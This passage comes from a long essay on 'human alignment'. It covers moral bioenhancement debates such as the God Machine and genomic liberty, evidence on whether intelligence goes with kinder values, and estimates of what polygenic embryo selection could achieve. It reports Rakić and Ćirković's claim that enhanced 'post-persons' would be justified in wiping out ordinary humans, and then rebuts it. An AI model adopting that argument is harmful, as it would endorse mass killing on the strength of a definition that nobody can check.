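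This is a good reply when enhancement only makes people more sympathetic. It shows that enhanced people would be as free as anyone else with the same character, but it doesn't address Habermas's worry about who chose that character. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* finds Harris inconsistent about why the freedom to do wrong matters. Harris links this freedom to both autonomy and virtue, and answering the concern about one may not settle the concern about the other.

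### The God Machine

Persson and Savulescu test the value of this freedom with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A mechanism in your brain would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly. You decide rightly for your own reasons, so it never intervenes. You could not have done otherwise, but you seem to deserve as much credit as someone who makes the same decision without the mechanism. Harris compares this to sitting in a room without knowing the door is locked, and says you are not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu answer that you still stay freely if you want to stay and never try the door.

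Persson and Savulescu then imagine a "God Machine", a computer that reads everyone's thoughts. When someone is about to decide to murder, torture or rape, it changes their mind within nanoseconds, without their noticing. It doesn't prevent petty theft or tax evasion, so people can still learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu don't expect anyone to build it in the foreseeable future. They don't call it moral enhancement, because it doesn't improve anyone's motives. They use it to argue that the freedom to commit atrocities isn't worth having. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes them as saying that any loss would be "outweighed by the fact that there are no victims".

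Harris calls the machine horrific, compares it to slavery, and asks who would regulate it. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review borderline cases. The worst acts would be on a permanent blacklist, and if assembly members were about to remove one, the machine would change their minds. They defend this by pointing out that democracies make mistakes, citing Hitler's rise in 1933. But the people who wrote the blacklist could also be wrong, and nobody could correct those mistakes.

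In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris asks whether anything that stops people from choosing to try to be good could properly be called a moral enhancement. That is partly a dispute about a label, which Persson and Savulescu don't use for the God Machine. *Better living through chemistry* has a better objection, based on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that freedom means not being dominated by anyone. On this view, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. The machine would therefore make people unfree even if it never intervened.

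This objection works even if Frankfurt is right about credit and blame. It also gives a useful test for human alignment, which is to check who would have power over enhanced people and whether those people could challenge it.

### Why volunteers may not be enough

In 2008, Persson and Savulescu argued that safe moral enhancement should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water", because the most dangerous people are unlikely to volunteer. Rakić and Ćirković (2016) quote this passage in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement* and note that Persson and Savulescu later took no firm position on compulsion.

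Well-meaning people might also decline moral enhancement because it creates a collective action problem. Each family bears the cost of its own decision but shares the benefit with everyone. Suppose that making a child more considerate costs a family £1,000, perhaps because considerate people do worse in competitive careers. Suppose it also saves society £10,000, spread evenly over 10 million families. If every family does it, each ends up £9,000 better off. But any one family that refuses saves £1,000 and loses only a tenth of a penny.

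A government could solve this problem without compulsion by paying each family slightly more than £1,000. Payment would be less effective with people who want to do harm, and they provide the stronger argument for compulsion.

The argument changes for embryos, because the parents decide. Most parents don't want a cruel child, so they might choose treatment even for a child who would have grown up to refuse it. Take-up could therefore be high even if no law required treatment. But the treatment would be voluntary only for the parents, and Habermas's objection is about the child.

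Rakić and Ćirković defend voluntary enhancement as a way to avoid both extinction and totalitarian rule. They warn against a bias towards "survival at any cost" and argue that a loss of freedom is already a kind of existential harm. They think the God Machine would be better named a "police machine" and note that the longer any mechanism of repression exists, the more likely someone is to misuse it. If the chance of misuse were 1% a year, for example, it would be about 63% over a century.

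Rakić and Ćirković want moral enhancement to encourage long-term thinking and respect for other people's liberty. These are sensible aims, but they don't explain how a voluntary programme would reach the few people who most need it. They say only that it might significantly reduce the danger. Such a reduction could still be worthwhile, and a free society may have to accept some remaining risk.

More worryingly, they also want to create "post-persons", who would have a higher moral status than people today because they would be cleverer and morally better. Nicholas Agar fears that such beings might sacrifice ordinary people, as ordinary people sacrifice animals in medical research. Rakić and Ćirković think this unlikely, since post-persons would presumably feel a duty towards the people who made them possible. But they add that if post-persons did decide to wipe everyone else out, this would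 be morally justified, because post-persons by definition make better moral judgements.

The definition can't support that conclusion. Nobody could check that a particular enhanced person met it, and a brilliant fanatic would also claim to meet it. Human alignment needs a standard that ordinary people can apply for themselves, and a plan to kill them all should count as strong evidence that something has gone wrong.

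### What parents may choose

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wants society to develop powerful methods of genetic enhancement but would not let the state compel parents to use them. *The principle of genomic liberty* gives parents a right against the state to choose their children's genomes, and compares this right to freedom of speech. Parents would have a very strong right not to intervene at all, so no law could make them select for kindness. They would also have strong rights to pass on their own traits, to bring a child closer to the average, and to promote the wellbeing of the child or of other people. They could therefore choose to have an unusually compassionate child.

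Benson-Tilsen would still let governments ban six kinds of choice:

- choices that are clearly very unsafe;
- choices that remove a core part of human nature, such as empathy or conscience;
- choices that would do extreme harm to other citizens;
- the use of someone's DNA without their consent;
- choices by parents who are too severely impaired to judge;
- choices that would leave a child permanently unable to communicate their state of mind.

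As an example of extreme harm to others, Benson-Tilsen describes a child who is one in a billion for disagreeableness and one in 600 for lack of conscientiousness, and who would probably be an extreme psychopath. Parents could still choose a child who is one in 40 for disagreeableness and one in six for lack of conscientiousness, since some such people may be creative geniuses. On a normal curve, the limit for disagreeableness therefore lies between two and six standard deviations above the average.

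That range is too wide to be much use for human alignment, because the harm a callous person can do depends on their ability. A degree of callousness that is merely unpleasant in most people could be disastrous in someone far cleverer than everyone else. The exception for extreme harm could cover this if governments set a stricter limit for radically enhanced children. But governments would need to predict character from genes much better than anyone can now.

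The ban on silencing exists because Benson-Tilsen expects children to grow up and say what they think of their parents' choices, so that later parents can learn from them. This partly answers Habermas, since the child can eventually answer back. This reasoning would allow a ban on making children so obedient that they can't say anything they haven't been told to say, but the ban would not cover children who are merely very obedient.

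The reader who feared that parents would forcibly align children with their own values raised this problem in an online debate with Benson-Tilsen. The reader imagines a girl, Sally, whose very conservative parents choose genes for conformity and social anxiety. If Sally later says she is happy with their choice, this proves little, because conformists are reluctant to complain. The reader thinks a child could recover from indoctrination alone, or from unusual genes alone, but perhaps not from both together, and wants to ban research on the genetics of such traits before a cult or dictatorship can combine the two.

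Benson-Tilsen replies that genes leave a lot of variation. If psychologists measured obedience on a scale like IQ, and parents chose genes that gave an average score of 130, a few per cent of the children would still score below 100, and more than one in a thousand below 85. These children could speak up for the rest. Benson-Tilsen also thinks clinics should refuse to offer extreme obedience, and later agreed to think more about banning research that would help an oppressive regime.

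A few outspoken children might be enough in a free country, but a dictatorship could imprison them. The principle doesn't protect states that create children themselves, and would let international bodies stop them from breeding "supersoldiers". It includes no account of how those bodies would enforce such a rule against a powerful state.

Someone in a related discussion imagined a cult that engineers its children to be very religious and obedient, then tells them that disobedience leads to eternal torment. The children would be delighted with their genes. Well-meant designs have the same problem, because a person designed to be compassionate would probably approve of compassion. Such approval is therefore weak evidence that the designers chose well, though complaints would be good evidence of a bad choice.

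### Rules for companies instead of characters

Benson-Tilsen's *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* looks for the basic mistake behind the early twentieth-century eugenics movement, which led to hundreds of thousands of forced or pressured sterilisations. Coercion and racism were central to the worst abuses, but some eugenic policies involved only one or neither. The essay identifies the common core as the belief that society can agree on which traits are good and should make sure that future children have them. It also describes how eugenicists kept policies after the original reasons for them had failed. When genetics showed that sterilisation would hardly change the gene pool, some eugenicists defended it as a way to save society the cost of caring for unwanted children.

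Human alignment comes uncomfortably close to that belief, because somebody has to decide which values are compatible with everyone else's welfare. The essay also warns that a large benefit to society can seem to justify overriding one person's freedom. Few benefits are larger than preventing human extinction, so people who fear it could talk themselves into doing almost anything to a child. This is a good reason to keep the standard undemanding and to be suspicious of anyone who wants to add to it.

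Kyle Munkittrick's "enhancement alignment" avoids the difficulty by setting norms for enhancement technologies and companies, and leaving the values of persons alone. Benson-Tilsen's essay suggests seven norms in a similar spirit:

1. Accept that people have different ideas of a good life.
2. Distrust state intervention in reproduction.
3. Reduce social pressure, for example through unbiased genetic counselling and privacy rules.
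4. Encourage parents to choose carefully and independently.
5. Make sure that the resulting children can object, and listen to them.
6. Prevent anyone from controlling the technology, through open science, licensing and competition law.
7. Take concerns about the technology seriously.

Norms like these would make it hard for one company or government to give a whole generation the same character. They would help people notice harmful side effects, and would preserve the variety that might let some enhanced people restrain others. They would not stop well-meaning parents from having a brilliant child who turned out to be malicious, and they work only if companies and governments are willing to follow them. These norms may be enough for modest enhancement, but leaving values alone under radical enhancement means trusting that hardly anyone will turn out badly, or that others can stop those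 who do.

### Does the objection apply to AI?

AI developers routinely choose values for their systems, and often want systems that are eager to serve. The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that if future AI systems have moral status, designing them to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a conscious space probe whose makers gave it an intense desire to dive into the Sun and send back data. The probe gets what it wants, but its makers still seem to have valued its life too little. Steve Petersen disagrees, arguing that if a robot truly enjoys doing laundry, its makers need not have wronged it by creating it that way.

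Petersen's argument has some force, since the robot would not otherwise exist and may have a good life. But the same reasoning would permit breeding cheerful human servants, which most people would find appalling. Someone who accepts the reasoning for robots but rejects it for people has to explain the difference. The difference cannot be that robots have no experiences and so cannot be wronged, because Petersen is discussing robots that are persons.

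Nobody knows whether present AI systems have interests. If they don't, designing their values wrongs nobody. Habermas's argument also applies poorly to them, because an AI system has no genome assembled by chance that its makers could have left alone. Developers who refused to choose a system's values would get whatever the training happened to produce. Harris values the freedom to fall, but most people would gladly have an AI system that was reliable rather than virtuous.

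So the two kinds of alignment differ morally, in addition to the difference in tools that Millidge describes. Even if scientists could edit a person's values as easily as a model's, they would usually have no right to. That limits what more research on human alignment could achieve, and is a reason to spend less on techniques for controlling people. If AI systems turned out to be persons, many of the same limits would apply to AI alignment.

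The aim of designing someone's values matters too. Making someone want to serve is much worse than making them unwilling to torture, because someone unwilling to torture can still live almost any life they choose. Bales's objection to servitude therefore counts heavily against breeding obedient geniuses, but much less against trying to ensure that geniuses have ordinary decency.

### Persuading instead of bypassing

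Harris and Habermas both allow for the influence of parents and teachers, who can give a child reasons that the child may eventually reject. People subject to the God Machine get no reasons and cannot reply. It is therefore useful to ask whether a method works through a person's own judgement or bypasses it.

The answer doesn't always depend on whether the method is biological. Threatening a child with hellfire is a form of upbringing, but it is meant to prevent the child from thinking about the alternatives. Persson and Savulescu say that the enhancement they want would make people feel more sympathy when they have reason to. It would bypass people's judgement once, when somebody made the change, but they would still have to judge who was suffering and what to do about it. Adults could agree to such a change after hearing the arguments, which makes it easier to defend for them than for embryos.

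Institutions such as courts and elections raise fewer objections of this kind, because they restrain people without altering what they want. People remain free to choose wrongly, and they can argue that a law is unjust and try to change it. A rule that no one person may control a dangerous laboratory would restrain an enhanced scientist without anyone inspecting or redesigning the scientist's character. Most people already accept restrictions like this at work.

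Much of the research on human alignment could therefore go ahead even if Habermas and Harris are right. Researchers could study how very able children respond to different kinds of moral education, and how institutions can restrain people who understand those institutions better than their designers did. Enhanced children who saw through a bad argument might also reject its conclusion, so teachers would do well to give them reasons that withstand scrutiny, and to admit when they don't have any.

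## Do more intelligent people have different values?

Teachers who give enhanced children good reasons are relying on the children to respond to those reasons. If intelligence itself made people more considerate, enhanced humans would need little deliberate alignment. Harris comes close to expecting this when he traces racism to false beliefs, which more intelligent people might drop sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares need only the weaker claim that the most able people have much the same motives as everyone else. If raising intelligence reliably made people kinder, it would also be a moral enhancement, and Persson and Savulescu would lose their main argument. Millidge worries less about the average than about a minority of brilliant psychopaths.

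### Cooperation that pays

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found a large difference between more and less intelligent groups. They recruited 792 students from the University of Warwick, each of whom took Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns. Two days later, the high scorers and low scorers returned for the main experiment in separate sessions. The experimenters did not tell the students how the groups had been formed.

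The students then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In each round, each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. After every round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again, so a game lasted four rounds on average. When a game ended, everyone got a new, anonymous partner.

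Both groups cooperated about equally often in the first few games. Over the session, the high scorers' cooperation rate rose to between 80% and 90%, while the low scorers' rate stayed at about 40%. Low scorers were more likely to defect immediately after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 units and usually lost them much more later. Proto and his co-authors compare this to "goal neglect", in which people understand a rule, and can even state it, but fail to follow it.

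The high scorers' behaviour could have been entirely selfish. Against a partner who cooperates until someone defects and then defects for the rest of the game, cooperating throughout earns 48 units in each of four rounds, or 192. Defecting throughout earns 50 once and 25 in each of the other three rounds, or 125. Against a partner who always defects, a player who cooperates in the first round and then defects earns 13 units less than one who defects from the start. With 67 units to gain and 13 to lose, a purely selfish player should try cooperation if there is more than about a 16% chance that the partner will reciprocate.

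Proto and colleagues also ran a version in which the chance of another round was only 50%. Games then lasted two rounds on average, the possible gain from cooperating shrank to 21 units, and cooperating was worthwhile only if the chance of reciprocation exceeded 38%. Cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one session of high scorers. By the last five games, an estimated 60% of high scorers always defected, compared with 4% in the longer games. Among low scorers, an estimated 77% always defected, compared with 44% in the longer games. The high scorers in the two versions were similar students, so a difference in character can hardly explain the change.

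Cooperation that benefits the cooperator is therefore weak evidence of good values. It shows that intelligent people are good at finding arrangements that benefit both sides, which is valuable in itself, but not whether they would still treat others well once they no longer needed to.

Other results from the same experiments fit this reading. The two groups gave similar answers when asked afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. They also behaved almost identically in a game where nobody could gain by betraying a cooperating partner. The experimenters sorted some students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism. More agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more often at the start, but most of the difference disappeared as the session went on. Intelligence instead affected what students learned to do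 as they played.

Proto and colleagues summarise an experiment by Stephen Burks and others that is more favourable to intelligence. In a trust game that each pair played only once, more intelligent people sent more money to their partners. When they received money, they returned more to partners who had trusted them and less to partners who had not. They could not gain from this in later rounds, so it looks like a real preference for fairness, or at least a strong habit of it, though it was fairness towards people who had treated them well first.

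### When abilities are unequal

Enhanced people would deal mostly with people less able than themselves, so mixed groups are more relevant than groups of similar ability. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, compared mixed groups with groups sorted by intelligence test score, using 214 participants in Heidelberg. In the first half of the session, groups of low scorers cooperated about 22 percentage points less often than mixed groups, and groups of high scorers about 10 points more often. Mixing raised cooperation and earnings overall, but high scorers did worse than they would have among themselves.

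Low scorers apparently learned to cooperate from high scorers, who taught partly by punishing. In mixed groups, high scorers were less willing to resume cooperating after a partner defected. The 2022 paper explains this with a model in which harsher strategies become more profitable because some players make more mistakes than others. The high scorers need not have felt contempt for their partners, but a less able person might not have distinguished this harshness from contempt.

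These students didn't know how their partners had scored. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell when players received information about intelligence. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when those partners were less able. In another game, the two players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes. When the difference in payoffs was small, more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

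This is probably the most worrying laboratory result for anyone who expects enhanced people to treat others well, because enhanced and unenhanced people would usually know who was enhanced. The stakes were small, though, and the participants were all well within the ordinary range of intelligence. The high scorers in Heidelberg had IQs from 102 to 127.

### What personality tests find

Personality questionnaires address values more directly, and far more people have taken them. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 272 samples totaling 162,636 people. Intelligence had a correlation of .00 with agreeableness and .02 with honesty–humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. A correlation of 0 means there is no linear relationship, and 1 means there is a perfect positive one.

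Results for narrower traits are less consistent. The altruism scale in one widely used questionnaire had a correlation of −.07 with intelligence. The compassion scale in another had a correlation of +.10, although only about 3,000 people had taken it. Altruism and compassion are similar enough that the choice of questions may matter as much as any real difference between more and less intelligent people.

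Such results can depend heavily on a single sample. *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023), another large compilation, reports a correlation of .26 between compassion and general mental ability, after correcting for measurement error. That would be substantial and very encouraging, but more than 99% of the 357,568 people behind it came from Project Talent, a survey of American high-school students in 1960. The correlation drops to −.01 in a companion set of tables, *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (Stanek and Ones, 2023). The more intelligent students in 1960 may have been more compassionate, or they may have been better at seeing which answers would please adults.

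More intelligent people have somewhat different values, but they differ mostly in how open they are to new ideas and other ways of life, rather than in how much they care about other people. Anglim and colleagues report that intelligence has a correlation of .16 with a scale on which high scorers hold liberal and unconventional views, and of .25 with an interest in ideas. Stanek and Ones report a correlation of .22 with tolerance. Openness may protect someone against bigotry, but it may also make them readier to entertain the strange moral arguments that worry Wei Dai.

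All these questionnaires rely on people's descriptions of themselves. A callous person who knows what a test is for can easily give answers that make them seem caring, and a more intelligent one might do it more convincingly.

### Psychopathy and crime

In *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019) combined many earlier studies and found that more intelligent people were, on average, very slightly less psychopathic (a correlation of −.07). The correlation with intelligence was −.13 for antisocial personality disorder, which psychiatrists diagnose mainly from behaviour, and −.11 for conduct disorder in young people. They also cite a meta-analysis in which higher intelligence protected people against becoming offenders.

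*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* covers 143 studies of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cold readiness to manipulate others). It found no meaningful relation between intelligence and any of the three traits. Intelligence did have a small negative correlation with the component of psychopathy that includes a history of crime.

For human alignment, the separate components of psychopathy matter more than the total score. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that intelligence was negatively related to the emotional component, which includes lack of empathy and remorse, but positively related to the interpersonal component, which includes charm, lying and manipulation. An impulsive psychopath of low intelligence usually harms a few people and goes to prison. A psychopath who can charm an investor or a cabinet is rarer and much more dangerous, and a low average psychopathy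 score among intelligent people does little to rule out such individuals.

Lower crime among intelligent people is also ambiguous evidence about their values. They tend to earn more and so have more to lose by stealing, and they may be better at avoiding arrest. Many studies of psychopathy recruit prisoners, and the standard checklist was designed for prisoners, so psychopaths clever enough to stay out of prison are less likely to appear in the data.

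### Able children forty years later

The best evidence about exceptionally able people comes from studies that find them young and follow them. Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971. It identified children who did extremely well on university entrance tests at about 13. In 2014 David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell described the later lives of 1,650 of them, all of whom had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning.

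By then the participants were around 50. About 4% had tenure at major research universities, and over 2% were senior executives at well-known companies. Together they had published 85 books and obtained 681 patents. Men and women divided their time between work and family differently, but their priorities were ordinary. An earlier follow-up by Lubinski, Benbow and David Schmidt compared some participants' values at 13 and at 33 and found moderate stability. This is mildly reassuring about value drift, at least in people who had always been highly intelligent.

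These results support the view that very able people are mostly normal, but they are weak evidence about rare disasters. Even if none of the 1,650 had ever tried to do something terrible, that would not rule out a rate of one dangerous person in 600, because a group of that size would still have more than a 5% chance of containing none. In the earlier arithmetic about ultimate harm, even a rate of one in a million was too high.

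Who enters and stays in such a study can also affect its results. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 Californian children with high IQs. He relied heavily on teachers to nominate candidates, and they presumably passed over some clever troublemakers. Stanley avoided that problem by using test scores, but someone still had to enter the child for the test, and children with neglectful parents were probably less likely to take it. People who lose touch over forty years may also differ from those who keep answering questionnaires.

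### Better arguments for the same beliefs

Intelligence might improve people's values, even without making them kinder, if it made them better at noticing their own mistakes, but the evidence is discouraging. In the early 1990s, the psychologist David Perkins and two colleagues asked people to list arguments on both sides of public questions. People with higher IQs thought of more arguments for their own side, but hardly any more for the other side.

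Dan Kahan and colleagues asked about 1,100 American adults to interpret a table of figures. Some were told that the figures showed whether a skin cream cured a rash, and others that the same figures showed whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers did much better than others on the skin cream version. On the handgun version, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people disagreed with each other more than the least numerate did. Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results, and it would be premature to conclude that intelligence makes people more biased in general. A research review by Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak concluded that the tendency to favour one's own side has very little to do with intelligence.

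Even that conclusion is a problem for anyone who expects enhanced people to reason their way to better values. If enhanced people are as biased as everyone else but much better at arguing, they will be harder to correct when they are wrong.

### Comparing people and changing one

The evidence so far compares people who happen to differ in intelligence. Enhancement would deliberately change or select a person's intelligence, which could affect their values quite differently.

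Upbringing could make intelligence and good character correlate even if intelligence doesn't improve character. Suppose half of all children grow up in calm homes, which raise IQ by 10 points and considerateness by 0.4 standard deviations, and that intelligence and considerateness are unrelated among children from the same kind of home. Across all children, the two would still have a correlation of about .07. That is as large as the correlation between intelligence and low psychopathy, yet in this example raising a child's intelligence by other means would not make the child more considerate.

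Income can have the same effect, since richer families can buy both better schooling and a safer neighbourhood. So can lead in paint or water, which lowers children's test scores and seems to make them more aggressive. Removing the lead would help with both. Choosing an embryo with a high polygenic score might raise test scores by the same amount without changing aggression, or might even increase aggression if the same variants affect both. Different ways of raising intelligence are therefore unlikely to all have the same side effects.

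The way a sample is selected can create a correlation as well as hide one. If a university admitted applicants for either high test scores or outstanding voluntary work, its highest-scoring students would on average have done less voluntary work, even if the two were unrelated among applicants. Anglim and colleagues did not correct for the narrower range of ability in groups such as students, though they think the effect is small.

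The cooperation experiments have the same limitation, though it is less obvious. The experimenters chose who played with whom, but they couldn't choose how intelligent anyone was. They did show that people's partners strongly affect how much they cooperate, because less able students in Heidelberg became much more cooperative without becoming any more intelligent.

Comparing siblings would remove many differences between families and would be closer to what embryo selection does. The Flynn effect, the long-term rise in IQ scores, is the nearest thing to a test of raising everyone's intelligence. While scores were rising, crime in many Western countries climbed for decades and then fell. Too much else was changing for this to prove anything, but rising test scores don't seem to reliably make a society better or worse behaved.

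### Running out of people

We would learn little about abilities that almost nobody has, even from a perfect study of living people. The table below shows how many of the world's 8.2 billion people would be at each level if ability followed a normal curve exactly. The last column shows how many would appear, on average, in a random sample the size of Anglim and colleagues' sample.

| Standard deviations above the mean | IQ | People alive | Expected in a sample of 162,636 |
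|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 130 | 187 million | 3,700 |
| 3 or more | 145 | 11 million | 220 |
| 4 or more | 160 | 260,000 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 175 | 2,400 | 0.05 |
| 6 or more | 190 | 8 | 0.0002 |
| 7 or more | 205 | 0.01 (probably none) | practically 0 |

The real numbers may differ, since test designers adjust the scale to produce a normal curve and nobody can check its shape so far from the middle. Ordinary tests also can't distinguish between these people, because they all answer nearly every question correctly. But the general pattern would hold even if the table contained large errors. Nearly everything psychologists know about intelligence and values comes from people less than three standard deviations above the mean.

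For modest enhancement, correlations are enough to estimate the effect. If intelligence and another trait have a linear relationship with correlation r, people k standard deviations above the mean in intelligence will differ from the mean in the other trait by an average of r × k standard deviations. A gain of 5 IQ points is a third of a standard deviation, so a correlation of −.07 with altruism implies a fall of only about 0.02 standard deviations. The proportion of people as callous as today's most callous 1% would rise to about 1.06%. A change that small doesn't call for a research programme, unless the method of enhancement has side effects.

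There is little evidence at the levels of intelligence that strong enhancement would produce. At four standard deviations above the mean, the same correlation would double the proportion of very callous people, from 1% to about 2%. The correlation of −.07 with psychopathy would instead reduce the proportion of people with very high psychopathy scores from 1% to about 0.5%. Both figures assume that the relationship stays linear. Anglim and colleagues found minimal evidence of nonlinearity, but their data included few people at this level.

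Either way, most strongly enhanced people would probably have fairly ordinary values, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. It is much harder to show that almost none would be dangerous. If researchers examined all 260,000 people in the table with IQs of 160 or more and found nobody who wanted to cause a catastrophe, the true proportion could still be as high as one in 87,000. At that rate, a dozen enhanced researchers would be reasonably safe, but a million enhanced people could include eleven or twelve who wanted to cause a catastrophe.

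There are no radically enhanced people to study. Even if none of the eight people with IQs of 190 or more were dangerous, that would still be compatible with almost a third of such people being dangerous. An IQ of 300 would be more than twice as far above the mean as theirs. Extending the two correlations to an IQ of 300 gives estimates from one very callous or psychopathic person in 1,800 to one in 12, and these estimates assume that the correlations stay linear at IQs nobody has ever had. Anyone who is confident that radically enhanced people would be kind, or that they would be cruel, is relying on a theory about minds rather than on measurements of them.

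## What genetic selection would do to values

Selecting embryos for intelligence could accidentally change the resulting people's values if the variants that raise intelligence also influence how people treat each other. Parents might also change values deliberately, by selecting for kindness or against callousness. Either way, the size of the change depends on how well polygenic scores predict the selected trait.

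### How a polygenic score works

Researchers build a genetic score for intelligence by running a genome-wide association study, which compares the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. Each person carries zero, one or two copies of each common genetic variant, and the researchers estimate how much each extra copy raises or lowers the average test result, usually by a tiny fraction of an IQ point. To score a new person, they multiply each variant's estimated effect by the number of copies that person carries and add up the results.

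Researchers then test the score on people who were not in the original study and measure how much of the variance in the trait it explains. That share is the square of the correlation between score and trait, so a score that explains 10% of the variance has a correlation of about .32 with the trait. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* (Lin et al., 2025) reports that the share for cognitive abilities had reached 11% among unrelated people.

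Scores work less well between siblings, partly because the variance of a score among one couple's children is only about half its variance in the whole population. Some of a score's success among unrelated people also doesn't come from the effects of their own genes. A variant may be more common in a prosperous region, or may lead parents to read more to their children. Such a variant helps predict which families have clever children, but it is useless for choosing between two embryos from the same family. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* points out that embryo selection only involves choices of this kind. Researchers can test a score on siblings instead of waiting for embryos to grow up, because siblings are related in the same way as embryos in a dish, as the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly notes in *Creating Future People* (2024).

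Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, studied 178,076 people from 77,832 families. They tested whether a sibling's difference from the family average in copies of a genetic variant goes with a difference in the trait. If one sibling has two copies and the other has one, the average is 1.5, so one is half a copy above it and the other is half a copy below. Chance decides which sibling gets the extra copy, so family wealth and parenting can't explain the result.

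Estimates of how much predictive power a cognitive score retains in this test vary widely. Lin and colleagues found that about half of that power came from differences between families. *Family income and polygenic scores are independently but not interactively associated with cognitive performance* reports that most of it came from those differences in a sample of children aged 9 and 10. The makers of a newer commercial score found that its effect was seven-eighths as large among 4,642 pairs of British siblings.

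### The best of ten embryos

Suppose that a score explains 10% of the variance in IQ among unrelated people. The IQs it predicts then have a standard deviation of .32 × 15, or 4.7 points. Among siblings, who have half the variance, the standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √2, or about 3.4 points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the family mean, so the expected gain is about 5 IQ points. In general:

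gain = 15 × r × k ÷ √2

Here r is the correlation between score and IQ, and k is the best embryo's expected lead over the average embryo, which is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The formula assumes that the score's effects are as large within families as between them. If they were half as large, the 5-point gain would fall to 2 or 3 points.

Published estimates differ mainly in how accurate a score they assume. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, were looking decades ahead. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, they assumed that siblings' predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. To achieve that, a score would have to explain half of the variance among unrelated people. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits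 Has Limited Utility*, used a real score that explained 4.3%. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men and simulated ten embryos for each of 500 pairs.

Two other estimates are upper limits, meant to show what a perfect score based on common variants could do. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis, assumes that these variants explain 33% of the variance, a figure from studies of unrelated people. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical article in a genetics newsletter, uses the 14% that Howe and colleagues found by comparing siblings.

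The newer commercial score appears to exceed that lower limit. Its effect within families corresponds to about 13% of the variance on a reasoning test that takes a few minutes, which is just under the limit. But such a short test measures ability with a lot of noise, and an embryo's genes affect the ability rather than the noise. Correcting for the noise raises the figure to about 20%. The correction is reasonable, though the makers keep the score's exact formula secret.

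| Estimate | Variance explained | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, real score | 4.3% | 3 points |
| The worked example above | 10% | 5 points |
| The Infinitesimal, upper limit | 14% | 6 points |
| Newer commercial score, after correction | 20% | 7 points |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, upper limit | 33% | 9 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom, hypothetical score | 50% | 11.5 points |

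Few couples would gain this much. A typical round of IVF produces about five usable embryos, which lowers Karavani and colleagues' estimate from 3 points to 2.5. Some embryos also fail to implant, and some pregnancies end in miscarriage. After allowing for such losses, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated a gain of 0.4 to 0.7 points with the best score available in 2016.

The result for any one child is also very uncertain. In an optimistic example, Karavani and colleagues suppose that selection raises a child's expected IQ to 106 and that the parents' abilities and the score together account for every genetic influence. The child's IQ would still have a 95% chance of being between 88 and 125, and about a one in four chance of being below 100.

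### Side effects of selecting for intelligence

A genetic correlation measures how much the same variants influence two traits. A value of 1 means the genetic influences on both traits are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means variants that raise one trait tend to lower the other.

A genetic correlation can arise in several ways. A variant may have two separate effects on the brain, or one trait may affect the other, for example if cleverer children find school less frustrating and so get into fewer fights. A correlation can also arise if well-educated people tend to marry law-abiding people, because their children will often inherit variants for both traits, even if no variant affects both. In that last case, selecting among siblings for one trait would change the other much less, because each child inherits the two sets of variants largely independently.

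Animal breeders have a standard formula for side effects:

change in second trait = gain in first trait × genetic correlation × (h₂ ÷ h₁)

Both changes are in standard deviations, and h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities, the shares of their variance that genes explain. The last factor matters when the second trait is much more heritable than the first. The Infinitesimal gives the example of choosing the best of ten embryos for educational attainment. Common variants explain only 4% of the differences in schooling within families, so even a perfect polygenic score would add just 0.22 standard deviations, or about ten months of school. Education has a genetic correlation of .28 with bipolar disorder, which has a heritability of 20%. Liability to bipolar disorder would therefore rise by 0.22 × .28 × 2.2, or about 0.14 standard deviations. If 1% of children would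 otherwise develop the disorder, about 1.4% would develop it after selection.

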